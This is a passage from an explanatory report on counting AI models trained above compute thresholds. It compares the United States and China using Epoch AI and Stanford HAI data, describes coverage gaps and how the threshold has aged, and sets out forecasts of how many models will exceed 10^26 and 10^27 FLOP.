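Other gaps lower the Chinese total. In a study of Chinese language models, Epoch AI wrote that despite a focused effort to find models from China, its coverage of them might still be worse than its coverage of others. It thought few were missing at the frontier. Less prominent models can take months to reach Epoch AI's database, and a model documented only in Chinese is more likely to be delayed.

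When a developer releases one model in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers to list the version that used the most compute. This lowers the totals for companies such as Alibaba. The three Qwen3 models in *UberWeb*, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, were all trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and Alibaba has also released larger ones.

Some Chinese developers aren't open either. Besides the 33 models on its list, Epoch AI had 22 that it thought were below 10^25 FLOP but couldn't be sure about. Those 22 included the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance.

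Our World in Data warns that the count may also leave out proprietary and secretive models. Epoch AI thinks the largest models usually become public, but smaller ones may not. Nobody knows how unannounced models are divided between countries.

Some of these errors last longer than others. Epoch AI can find an overlooked Chinese model years later, as it has with dozens since its first count, but a closed model may never get a compute figure unless its developer or a leak reveals more. The count for 2025 and 2026 therefore probably understates the United States more than China, and late additions won't fix that.

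### How the threshold has aged

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5,000 times the threshold. When Epoch AI published its first count in April 2024, the largest model was Gemini Ultra, which it later estimated at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 500 times the threshold. GPT-3, in 2020, was at only three times the threshold. The threshold would now have to be 10^24 FLOP to be as far below the largest known model as it was in April 2024.

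The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. A run of 10^23 FLOP has also become cheaper, as the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices fell at the same rate, a run that cost $300,000 in December 2023 would cost about $90,000 today.

Ten of the 13 open-weight models in *UberWeb* were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, though only one of the 13 has more than 8 billion parameters.

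Qwen3-1.7B, trained with about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and Grok 4, trained with roughly 1,350 times as much compute, each add one to the count. As the frontier rises further above the threshold, the count depends more and more on how many modest models a country releases.

### Forecasts for higher thresholds

The same thing should happen to higher thresholds in time. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast how many notable models would exceed each threshold by 2030. It first projected the size of each year's largest training run from trends in spending on the computers, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest much as they were from 2010 to 2024. It projected the number of notable models per year, drew that many at random from the distribution and counted those above each threshold.

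The forecast has three scenarios. The median one continues past trends, with the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off because progress is disappointing. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
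|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

These numbers cover only notable models and count only separate training runs. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 count as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. The true totals would be much higher at compute levels well below the frontier. Of the at least 324 models that Epoch AI put above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, only 84 were notable and had compute estimates.

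A month earlier, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) had forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

Epoch AI's median forecast was 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026. Its mid-2025 list had two models with estimates that high, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, though the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. Grok 4 made a third. There may well be many more, but most of the likely candidates come from companies that publish no training details, so the forecast could be right without anyone outside those companies being able to confirm it.

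The evidence is a little better for 10^27. In Epoch AI's median scenario, models reach that level about a year after they reach 10^26, which would have been in 2026. But in September 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest known model, at half that level. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written after the release of GPT-5 in summer 2025, helps explain the delay. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, and didn't expect one until 2027. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, but it also needed them for experiments and for running its products. Companies had also found that further training of existing models was a cheaper way to improve them.

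The median scenario may also have overestimated the number of models. It assumed 18% more notable models with compute estimates each year, but Stanford HAI found slightly fewer notable models of all kinds in 2025 than in 2024, though late additions could still reverse that.

### The gap between the United States and China on other measures

China's narrow lead among large-scale models disappears on most other counts:

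| Measure | United States | China | American models per Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale models from one country alone, to September 2025 | 151 | 169 | 0.9 |
| Models above 10^25 FLOP, mid-2025 | 26 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Notable models released in 2024, as first published | 40 | 15 | 2.7 |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |

The American lead is widest above 10^25 FLOP because few companies can afford such large runs, and most of those are American. The list also leaves out adaptations of models already on it, which can add to a country's total at the lower threshold. Epoch AI's search was also uneven. Epoch AI exhaustively reviewed the recent releases of seven companies, of which only ByteDance was Chinese, although it also checked two Chinese leaderboards. Still, the American lead is fairly safe, because China would only tie with the United States if all 22 of the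 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out were Chinese and above the threshold.

Epoch AI's study of Chinese language models instead compared how fast training compute grew. Using data from January 2025, Epoch AI took the models that were among the ten largest in China or in the rest of the world when they came out, then kept those that worked with language. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold a year elsewhere. At China's rate, it would need about two years to reach the level the rest of the world had already reached.

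Two years of growth at 2.9-fold a year multiplies compute by about eight, which was roughly the gap between the leading models. Another way of fitting the trends gave 3.5-fold growth in China and a delay of a year and a half, which implies a factor of six or seven. The study shows China further behind than the large-scale count does because it excludes everything below the top ten, where China has many of its models. The study is also nearly two years old. For eleven of the most important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only compute estimates were based on benchmarks, though adding these models made little difference to the result.

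The study would be harder to repeat now. Stanford HAI still finds that American models use more training compute than Chinese ones, but says it can't fully substantiate the comparison for recent years because American developers haven't reported their figures.

If the training compute of all notable models were added up, instead of the models being counted, a small model would not be given the same weight as Grok 4. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, by the writer Dror Poleg, does this, splitting the compute of multinational models equally between the countries involved, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. But this method leaves out models without a compute estimate, and omitting one frontier model could lower a country's total more than omitting hundreds of small ones.

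Secrecy affects the AI Index's count of notable models less, because a model can qualify through its users, citations or performance even if its training compute is unknown. That helps the United States, and notability has also tended to favour American models. Epoch AI dropped the notability requirement from its study of Chinese compute because Chinese models had been less likely to meet it.

The American lead over China in the AI Index's model counts has apparently narrowed, though the size of the change is uncertain. Fudan University reports the earlier counts as 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023, and 40 and 15 for 2024. For 2025, the chapter in the 2026 edition lists 50 American and 30 Chinese models, but Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter lists 59 and 35. Both pairs give a ratio of about 1.7 to one.

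The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count had doubled from 15 to 30 in a year, while the US count had grown more modestly. But Stanford HAI writes that releases fell in every major region in 2025. If so, the revised 2024 figures must be above 30 for China and above 50 for the United States. China's apparent doubling therefore comes from comparing the 2025 figure with an old 2024 figure that lacked models Epoch AI added later.
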